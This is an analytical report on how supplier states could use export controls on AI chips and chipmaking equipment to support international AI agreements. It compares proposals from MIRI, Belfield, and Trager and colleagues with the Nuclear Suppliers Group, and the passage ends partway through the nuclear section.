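# Controlling chips and chipmaking equipment to limit AI in states outside an agreement

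## Who makes AI chips, and which states an agreement leaves outside

States whose firms make advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, can control the supply by blocking sales to certain other states or allowing sales only on conditions. The United States has used such controls against China since October 2022. Some researchers now also propose using them to support international agreements on AI. No such agreement exists yet, so most of what is known about these controls comes from their use against China.

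An agreement binds only the states that join it. If a group of states agrees to cap the size of AI training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes, a state that has not joined (a non-party state) may still train as large a model as it can. But it needs chips to do so, and at present it has to buy them, or the equipment to make them, from firms in a few supplier states. If those supplier states are all members, they can block the sales. Whether this would work depends first on who makes the chips and equipment.

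### From design software to server rack

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The AI chips that data centres buy each contain several pieces of silicon in one package: logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory beside them.

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the tens of billions of transistors on a logic die. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author preprint that compiles market shares for each step of AI supply as of July 2026, puts three firms' combined share of this software at 74 percent. The main vendors are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany.

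American firms also do most of the chip design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Google splits the work on its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with Broadcom: Google designs the architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the manufacturing and sells the finished chips to Google. This account comes from the *Methodology* for the chip-sales data of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

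The size of Nvidia's lead depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026 attribute over 60 percent of all AI computing capacity to Nvidia chips, and much of the rest to Google and Amazon chips. Akimitsu attributes 86 percent of accelerators to a single firm, evidently Nvidia, but does not state whether this is a share of revenue, units or computing power. A share of revenue would largely exclude the chips that Google and Amazon order for their own data centres, which may explain the gap.

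None of these designers makes its own AI chips. They send their designs to a foundry, which runs chip factories (fabs) for other companies. A fab builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern, and other machines deposit, etch and inspect the material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes EUV machines. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older brief from a Georgetown University research centre, traced essential lithography equipment of all kinds to the Netherlands and Japan, and deposition, etching and inspection tools mainly to the United States and Japan. Applied Materials and Lam Research are large American toolmakers, and Tokyo Electron is the main Japanese one. Toolmaking as a whole is less of a bottleneck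 than EUV. Akimitsu puts the combined share of the top five equipment firms at 70 percent, and that of the top five makers of blank wafers at 90 percent.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its share of all contract chipmaking revenue is lower, at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 percent for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung also fabricates leading-edge logic, and Intel is trying to win outside customers for its American fabs. Most of TSMC's advanced capacity is in Taiwan. Akimitsu puts the island's share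 of leading-edge logic at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and TSMC's first Arizona fab now makes four-nanometre chips, one generation behind those in the newest accelerators.

Ordinary memory delivers data too slowly for a logic die to be of much use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking several memory dies beside the processor. Three firms sell it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18 (the sum is 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, so the ranking can change quickly while the sellers stay the same. Over the same year the Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of DRAM, the broader class of memory to which HBM belongs, from 4 to 10 percent, but it is not listed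 among the HBM sellers.

Packaging then joins logic and memory on one base. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the work at 90 percent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its monthly capacity target to 125,000 wafers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that packaging, once a cheap finishing step, now determines a chip's bandwidth, its power use and how many of the expensive dies end up in a working product.

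Finally, contractors mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. Server companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell many of the machines that reach customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes server hardware as much harder to trace than the chips, with production in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Controls that began only at this stage would require monitoring far more firms than controls that began at the foundry.

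China is the dominant supplier of some materials at the start of the chain, so it too can withhold supplies from the United States and its allies. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts, and processes 90 percent of rare earths. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States.

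### Why a narrow chain is easier to control

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The HBM shares above give 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913, equivalent to about two and a half equal firms. Akimitsu gives scores of 2,030 for design software, 8,100 for CoWoS packaging and 10,000 for EUV lithography. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of AI models about 1,150. Anyone choosing where to apply pressure will therefore find many more substitutes among model developers than among hardware suppliers.

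Refusing to sell a good hurts a buyer only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere, so the number of producers matters. Each additional producer is another possible seller, and often adds another government that has to write and enforce an export rule. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the civilian goods that could be used for nuclear weapons, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three, and the firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs that an inspector would have to monitor.

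Refusing to supply an input also does a different kind of harm from raising its price, as a monopolist might. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds only about 0.1 percent to the cost of the product. Akimitsu points out that even a steep rise in the price of a mineral such as gallium barely changes the price of a chip, but that a chipmaker with no gallium cannot make the chip at all. Export controls on EUV machines or HBM likewise cut off supply, so a rich buyer cannot get them by paying more.

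A buyer might respond by making the good itself, but this is slow. Even a company as experienced as TSMC needs two to four years to build a fab, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. The memory industry had over 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones now, because repeated gluts bankrupted the others. Belfield reads the high profit margins of the near-monopolies as a sign that entry is hard, since other companies have tried to compete for those profits and failed. This inference is reasonable for commercial firms but weaker for a government that would accept decades of losses to have its own supply. Market shares reflect current sales and don't show how far such a government would get.

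The chip shortage in 2026 adds to the suppliers' leverage, though this may not last. When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to a newer product that American customers had already ordered. A supplier loses little revenue by refusing one buyer while others are waiting. In a glut, the same refusal would leave factories idle, and firms would lobby harder against it.

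Concentrated production also has a drawback for the states imposing controls, because a state that hosts the only producer can end the control by itself. If the Netherlands kept selling EUV machines to a non-party state, the other members together could not make up for it.

Members of an agreement could in principle try to withhold training data, algorithms or finished models instead of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why proposals favour controlling computing power. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is also quantifiable, because the number and type of chips give a rough ceiling on how much training their owner can do in a month. Algorithms are much worse on all three counts. A researcher can publish one or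 recreate it from memory for a new employer, and the original holder still has it, so there is no shipment to stop or stock to run down. Anyone with access to data sets and trained models can copy them, whereas each chip has to be manufactured and can be in only one place at a time.

Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, and new generations make old chips uncompetitive sooner than that, so Belfield thinks they are hard to stockpile. A state that bought heavily before an agreement took effect would keep its chips but fall behind. AI chips are also a small, recognisable part of the chip trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix units distinguish them from other processors. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are under 1 percent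 of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. That was in 2024, and the AI share of advanced production has grown a lot since, but a control on AI chips would still leave nearly all chip trade unaffected.

These advantages have limits. A seller can refuse to sell to a buyer, but once a chip is sold, it can be moved to another country, or customers abroad can rent it over a network. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so a state can build more capable AI with the same number of chips.

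### Joint and allied agreements

The effect of chip controls depends heavily on which states are outside the agreement. A *joint agreement* is one that the United States and China lead together. The other supplier states would also have to be members, so the states outside would be those without an advanced chip industry. An *allied agreement* includes the United States and its allies and leaves China outside.

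Under a joint agreement, a non-party state would lack every step of the supply chain. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers of AI chips that might resent conditions on their supply. They are fair examples of such states because they have money, energy and ambition in AI, but neither makes advanced chips. Such a state could try to smuggle chips, rent them, rely on the chips it already has, or start an industry almost from nothing. It could not turn to China instead, because China would also be a member and would have to withhold its own AI chips, foundry services and memory from outsiders, as the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would.

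Belfield, writing in 2024, thought an agreement was more likely to be made without China than with it, given the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at the export controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. The main state outside the agreement would then be a major chipmaker. Three of the world's ten largest foundries are Chinese (SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip), with a combined 8.5 percent of foundry revenue, based on figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Two of the six sellers of AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, Huawei and Cambricon, are also Chinese. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier AI models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, against 68 from American ones. China could use its control over gallium supplies to retaliate, and it could sell chips to other states outside the agreement, which would weaken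 the agreement's ability to limit AI in all of them.

The export controls since 2022 are close to a trial run of the allied agreement. They are a less reliable guide to a joint agreement, because they may overstate how well it would work in some respects and understate it in others.

China is close to the best case for domestic production by an outsider. It began with working fabs, a memory industry, a huge home market and a government willing to spend. A smaller state would very likely do worse where China has struggled to replace a foreign supplier, and it might not be able to succeed where China has.

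Evidence about smuggling into China is harder to apply to a small state. A small state has fewer firms and less money to put into smuggling, but it may also need far fewer chips to matter. The number of smuggled chips that would be a tiny share of China's total could therefore be a large share of a small state's.

The cost to suppliers also differs by country. Epoch AI estimates that the chip versions Nvidia made specially for China accounted for around 15 percent of its sales while their export was legal. Few other countries buy on that scale, and a control should be easier to maintain when suppliers lose less revenue from it. The Gulf states could be an exception.

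States outside an agreement would also have different incentives from China's today. Belfield observed that, as of 2024, the American controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas his proposed agreement would restore supply to any state that accepted its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that let an international body check how a state uses controlled goods. Washington has since allowed some sales of the H200, but it has never offered China supply in return for joining an AI agreement. A government that could regain supply by joining would have less reason to spend tens of billions on its own fabs, so a typical non-party state would probably try less hard than China to become self-sufficient.

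The controls have targeted China since 2022, so they provide no evidence of how well China would police exports of its own AI chips under an agreement it had helped to write.

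## What proposed AI agreements would deny to non-party states

Researchers have proposed several agreements whose members would withhold AI chips from non-party states. These proposals differ most in what a government must accept before it can buy chips. The strictest would ban large training runs in every member state, while others would let members keep training large models under supervision.

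### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until they can develop it safely. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are written as treaties, with numbered articles and a commentary. The United States and China would jointly lead the 2025 agreement.

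Parties would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that used more than 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limits are low enough that no party could have trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that MIRI counted as near the state of the art in August 2025 and estimates took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

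Inspectors can't easily count the operations in an undeclared training run, so MIRI adds a limit on hardware. Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The threshold also fits the training limits. An H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. Sixteen of them running at half their 8-bit peak, which MIRI calls realistic but optimistic, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

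By the same arithmetic, a non-party state would need few chips to exceed the members' own ceiling. With 100 H100s it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, and with 1,000 in 12 days. To hold outsiders below that ceiling, suppliers would have to stop shipments of a few hundred chips, as well as the tens of thousands that fill a large data centre.

The number of chips needed could also fall over time. Parties would ban research into more efficient training, but a non-party state would be free to continue it. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in two years 100 chips could do what takes 900 today. Progress outside the agreement would probably be slower, because most leading researchers work in the states that would have to join.

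The fourth paragraph of Article VI bars parties from selling or transferring AI chips or chipmaking equipment unless the agreement's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Sales to non-party states face a presumption of denial, which in export licensing means that officials refuse unless the applicant can show a special reason for approval. The 16-chip allowance doesn't apply to these sales, so the presumption covers even a single AI chip.

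The fifth paragraph would also require parties to get authorisation before selling a non-party state any chip made on a 28-nanometre or newer process, or the equipment for making such chips. That process dates from about 2011, so the rule extends far beyond AI chips and covers the main processors in current phones and laptops. The paragraph sets no presumption for or against authorisation, and no rule for finished goods containing these chips. Officials could grant authorisation routinely, or they could use the requirement to impose something close to an embargo on modern electronics. A strict reading would put much more pressure on non-party states than a control on AI chips alone. However, it would also disrupt the chip trade that the narrower control would leave unaffected, and the parties' own chipmakers would lose those sales.

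Article VI restricts where chips go but not who may use them. A customer in a non-party state could still rent chips in a party's data centre, where inspectors would check for prohibited training. MIRI adds that parties could later ban such rentals or cut non-party states off from finished AI models.

### Why equipment gets stricter treatment than chips

Parties would also face limits on what they could buy from each other. Sales of AI chips would have a presumption of approval as long as the technical body tracked them. Sales of lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment would have no such presumption. The whole Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, would have to consent to each sale and would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

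The reason, given in the commentary on the earlier draft at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and repeated by MIRI, is that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. The worst case would be a state that joined the agreement, used imported equipment to build its own supply chain, and then withdrew.

Suppose a chip stays useful for four years. A state that buys 100,000 chips and then leaves the agreement will have no useful ones four years later. A state that owns a fab making 25,000 chips a year can replace its chips as they age and keep 100,000 useful ones for as long as the fab runs. A real fab also needs spare parts, memory and materials from abroad, so suppliers could still slow it down. But they would have to keep withholding these indefinitely, whereas the state that bought finished chips would run out without any further effort by suppliers.

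The voting rule further tightens the restriction on equipment. The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. The restriction covers sales within a party as well as between parties. Read literally, Applied Materials would need Beijing's consent to sell an American fab a tool for making AI chips, and ASML would need the consent of both governments to sell an EUV machine to Samsung. Washington could also keep blocking EUV sales to China, which would then have accepted the training ban and still lack the machines that current export controls deny it.

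In the earlier version, an international agency would make these decisions under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most council votes would need only a majority. The later draft instead gives a veto to the two largest AI powers, the United States and China. They might refuse to join without one, but the veto would make every other party's fabs depend on relations between the two countries.

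Taiwan is a problem for any rule that depends on which states have joined. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to let it sign as a state. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, ASML's sales of machines to TSMC would face a presumption of denial. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

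### Chips in return for supervision

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require less of its members. Each government would regulate its AI developers to the standards of a proposed International AI Agency, with no fixed limit on the size of training runs. Companies would notify their government before a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that several governments were using in 2024 and that is a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. They would also report how they protect the model from theft. Later they might also have to assess the risks in advance and let outsiders test the model.

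Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Supplier states give each state-of-the-art AI chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. They add a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and they audit sellers and data centres at random.
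3. They require security features in the chips themselves. One option is a co-processor that slows or stops the chip unless it keeps receiving a signed approval.
4. They refuse large quantities of these chips to states that stay outside the agency's safeguards.

Only the fourth phase offers outsiders a deal. The first three strengthen existing export controls, and supplier states could complete them without ever agreeing on the fourth. Belfield counts this as an advantage because it keeps open the option of a later agreement. A state already under export controls would see it as a drawback, since chips would become harder to get years before there was an agreement to join.

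In the third phase, suppliers could also sell chips with slow interconnections to states they did not fully trust, instead of refusing them outright. Such chips can run finished models but are hard to link by the thousands for a large training run. If a refused state later met the safeguards, the members would reassess it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions. An International AI Organization would check whether a state has written the agreed standards into law and whether its regulators can enforce them. National regulators, not the organization, would license companies, for example by requiring a licence for any model above 10²⁴ FLOP and for any data centre with more than 1,000 AI chips. The approach is modelled on civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, where international bodies also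 set standards and assess how well states apply them.

Certified states would refuse to export specialised chips, other inputs to AI, and AI models and products to uncertified states. They would also refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The import ban would put pressure on states that a chip ban would hardly affect. A country that makes its own AI chips may have little need for foreign ones, but its exporters would suffer if they lost most of the world's large markets.

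Customs officers would probably struggle to apply such a ban. They could not tell from inspecting a shipment of machine parts whether an AI model helped to design them, or where its developer trained it. Trager and colleagues concede that governments find software harder to control than physical goods, and that export-control systems would need further development to handle it. The ban would probably work best on AI services sold openly under a developer's name, and worst on ordinary goods that AI helped to design or make.

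Two further limits weaken the bargain. Certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since governments also control exports for other reasons. Suppliers could still refuse a certified state that they consider a rival. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could import chips for supervised commercial use and then move them to a military project, which the organisation would not oversee. An international registry of hardware might reveal the transfer, but Trager and colleagues treat the registry as optional.

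*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the nuclear comparison furthest. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium by tracking them, licensing their export and trying to stop diversion. It is a strategy for governments rather than a draft agreement, so it has no members or accession procedure. Its chip controls mainly target terrorists and other rogue actors. To restrain rival powers, it relies mostly on the threat that they would sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

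| Design | What suppliers withhold | From whom | Who decides | How a state gains access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other modern chips without authorisation | Non-party states; for equipment, also parties that might divert it or leave | A technical body, subject to a US and a Chinese veto | It joins and accepts the training ban and inspections; equipment still needs case-by-case consent |
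| Belfield | Large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, and the most advanced equipment | States that do not meet the agency's safeguards | Member states, relying on the agency's monitoring | It meets the safeguards, and members reassess it |
| Trager and colleagues | Specialised chips, AI models and AI products; also access to import markets | Uncertified jurisdictions | The organisation certifies; national laws enforce | It adopts and enforces the standards and gains certification |
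| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Advanced AI chips | Mainly rogue actors | Exporting governments | There is no membership; exporters license sales |

### Which states would gain by joining

Much of the case for these agreements relies on the idea that states would join to get access to chips. Belfield argues that even governments that disliked the regime would join to keep their supply. MIRI also describes the right to make and own chips as an incentive to join.

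Whether access to chips is an incentive to join an agreement depends on what a state could get without joining. If a government can already rent chips, smuggle them or make its own, membership gives it only whatever access it would otherwise lack. That extra access, together with avoiding any penalties for staying out, has to outweigh the burden of the obligations. This balance varies a great deal between states.

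Most countries use AI but have no plans to train large models, so the obligations of joining would be light for them. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would not restrict anything they plan to do, and under the scheme of Trager and colleagues a small state could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms on its behalf. But such a state may not gain much by joining. Under MIRI's draft, customers in non-party states could still rent chips abroad, so a country that only wants to run AI models for its banks and hospitals could do so without signing. Joining would let it have the hardware on its own soil, which foreigners could not switch off as easily as a rented service. If parties banned rentals, joining would become much more attractive, but outsiders would also have better grounds for calling the agreement coercive.

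MIRI's proposal would give chips to a state that wants to train leading models only if it agreed not to use them for that. Such a state might well accept the proposals by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, because it could still train large models under supervision. A Gulf state is probably the best candidate for this kind of bargain.

Inspections would deter some governments from joining, whatever their plans. Under MIRI's terms, a party must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so a government on bad terms with either would be giving a rival detailed information about its computing capacity. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators do most of the inspecting of companies, partly to ease such worries.

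Access to chips would also be a weak incentive for China to join an allied agreement, because China already makes some of its own. It needs advanced chipmaking equipment more than finished chips, but suppliers would be least willing to sell that equipment to a state that might later leave.

Some states might see lax regulation as a business opportunity. Belfield calls them compute havens, by analogy with tax havens, because they would attract developers who wanted to escape the rules elsewhere. Joining an agreement would mean giving up that business. But a haven would need chips to attract developers, so suppliers could stop it by withholding them, whether or not it joined.

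The inducement therefore works best on states that were unlikely to train dangerous models anyway. Their membership would still be useful because each new member has to keep track of its chips, leaving smugglers fewer places to buy them. For the states that cause most concern, an agreement would depend on denying them chips or threatening them.

MIRI openly proposes penalties that would begin with sanctions and visa bans. Article XII would also permit cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort against any state developing superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. Article I of the earlier draft at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies goes further and would let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A non-party state with a large data centre would therefore break a rule it had never accepted. Avoiding attack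 is thus part of what MIRI calls an incentive to join, and many governments would see that as an ultimatum.

The evidence on inducements is only indirect. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that international agreements are most likely to achieve their aims when their enforcement is linked to trade and finance laws. This supports the general approach but does not show that access to one product, which buyers may be able to rent or eventually make, would be enough.

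### Joining, building up and leaving

A state might join an agreement, buy chips, and then leave with them. Article XV of MIRI's proposed agreement lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the party must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over its chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can face the same sanctions and attacks as any other non-party state.

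The clause covers chips the state owned before joining as well as those it bought as a member. A state with many chips would therefore risk losing more by joining and then leaving than by never joining, unless it expected an attack either way. Softer terms would make it easier to join, but also easier to leave with the hardware.

The 12 months' notice would also not help against a state that broke the rules. On the same assumptions as before, a party with 100,000 H100-equivalents in its territory could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. Inspectors might notice at once, but other governments would have little time to respond. MIRI acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and points out that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

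Parties can't prevent a member from leaving, so they limit equipment to control what it would have if it left. The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no party could build up a large surplus before withdrawing. Members that want their own chip industry for ordinary commercial reasons would have to persuade two foreign governments, perhaps years in advance, that they would never leave.

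MIRI also lists stronger measures that it left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Parties could also build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, or place important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. The chips that need renewed approval resemble the signed approvals in the third phase of Belfield's plan. They would deal with withdrawal most directly, because a departing state's chips would stop working when the approvals ended. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that developing on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years, and it had seen little progress since then. Buyers may also object to running their public services on hardware that foreign governments can disable.

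Belfield sets no terms for withdrawal. A state that left would lose access to new chips but keep the ones it had, unless suppliers could disable them remotely. Losing access is a serious threat only while new chips are much better than old ones and nobody else sells them.

Trager and colleagues propose restricting uncertified jurisdictions' access to markets. They suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified jurisdiction would risk its own certification. Agreements are usually difficult to enforce because each government would prefer that others punish violators. Under this rule, violators would be punished by default, and governments would have to organise themselves to avoid it.

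The rule would be hard on a small state that left, but it might not survive if a large one did. If the United States withdrew, every remaining member would have to restrict its trade with it in chips and AI products or lose its own certification. Many would probably prefer to drop the condition. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's exit could start such a cascade, and that the agreement might fall back to a weaker form or collapse.

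## The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model

Governments already withhold nuclear technology from states that stay outside an agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of exporting states, has set common conditions for nuclear sales since the 1970s. Belfield presents the Secure Chips Agreement as a non-proliferation treaty for chips. The NSG's record covers about 50 years and dozens of buyers, far more than the record of the chip controls.

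### How the group came about

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) identifies producing the fissile material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Civilian nuclear industries do both, so a government can acquire plants for electricity and later use them for bombs.

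Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate that governments set up in 1957. In return, suppliers help them with civilian nuclear power. The treaty also restricts sales to states that stay outside it. Under Article III, paragraph 2, a party may sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA applies safeguards to the material. According to a United Nations conference document (2000), this provision matters because a buyer outside the treaty may have accepted no other obligation against proliferation.

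The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not list the equipment it covers. In 1970 the United States brought the main suppliers together to agree on a list. They met as the Zangger Committee, an informal body that the Soviet Union soon joined.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed how much a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, uses archives from several countries to show how India used competition among its suppliers to get better terms. In 1955, while the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's programme accepted an invitation to Moscow and left the Americans unsure whether he had received a Soviet offer. India also let Britain know that other governments were interested in working with India, and Britain handed over the designs for India's first research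 reactor. India refused international safeguards on its imports and negotiated separate terms with each seller. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from a Canadian-supplied reactor and a reprocessing plant that used American technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union began assembling the NSG the following year. Its members agreed on guidelines in 1977, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and the IAEA published them in 1978 as document INFCIRC/254. One of the letters reproduced in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) came from Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union as well as France, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Both sides of the Cold War therefore cooperated in the group from the start, which an allied agreement on chips could not copy.

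The group acknowledges in *What are the NSG Guidelines?* that it then held no regular meetings until 1991. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme that relied heavily on industrial goods bought abroad. In 1992 the group added guidelines for such goods and tightened its main condition of supply.

### What a buyer must accept

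The NSG keeps two lists. The trigger list covers nuclear material and goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel plants and enrichment plants. It is called the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers safeguards. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals.

The 2016 revision of the trigger-list guidelines, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), had the support of 48 governments, including China and Russia. Before selling a listed item to a state without nuclear weapons, a supplier should make sure that the buyer:

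1. formally promises not to use the item for any nuclear explosive;
2. protects it against theft to an agreed standard;
3. has an agreement in force that places all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, present and future, under IAEA safeguards;
4. will resell the item only to someone who gives the same promises.

Even if the buyer meets all four conditions, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation.

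The third condition dates from 1992 and is stricter than the NPT's rule on exports. Under Article III, a state outside the treaty could run an inspected imported reactor next to an uninspected one of its own. The NSG's condition makes such a state open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection or give up imports. States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons already have to accept these inspections, so the condition mainly affects states outside the treaty. It is the closest nuclear equivalent to making chip sales depend on membership of an AI agreement, although the NSG requires only the inspections, not treaty membership.

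The guidelines allow two exceptions to this condition. A supplier may sell what a buyer needs to run an existing plant safely, and it may honour agreements it made before 3 April 1992, or before it joined if that was later.

The guidelines also exempt small quantities. A supplier can export up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium to a country in a calendar year before the guidelines apply. The limit covers all of the supplier's exports to that country, so a buyer can't avoid it by splitting an order among several companies. A chip agreement could set a similar annual allowance for each country, which would spare universities and small firms a licence application. MIRI's proposal includes no such allowance for non-party states.

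Enrichment and reprocessing plants have much stricter rules. The buyer must be a party to the NPT, comply fully with it, and already have effective export controls. Suppliers should offer an enrichment plant only on terms that let the buyer operate it without being able to copy it. They should also seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium beyond 20 percent, well below the level usual in weapons. MIRI's draft likewise treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips.

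Members also notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export. Any other member is then expected to consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale, so that the buyer can't just go to another supplier. Under the trigger-list guidelines, suppliers should be especially cautious about sensitive sales to a state if more than one member has an active denial notice against buyers there.

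The group's guidelines are not binding in international law. They state what suppliers "should" do, and each government has to write the rules into its own export law and decide on its own licences. If the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards obligations, members meet within a month to compare their policies and agree on a response, but each government decides whether to suspend its own sales. Changes to the guidelines need unanimous consent and new members are admitted by consensus, so a single member can block a stricter rule or a new applicant, but it cannot veto another member's exports.

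### Where the controls held and where they failed

The group's clearest success has been in nearly ending sales of complete enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe finds that few have taken place since 1975, all under strict safeguards. American pressure on individual suppliers and buyers also helped. In 1976 it stopped a planned French sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea, which never built a bomb, and in 1978 it stopped a similar sale to Pakistan.

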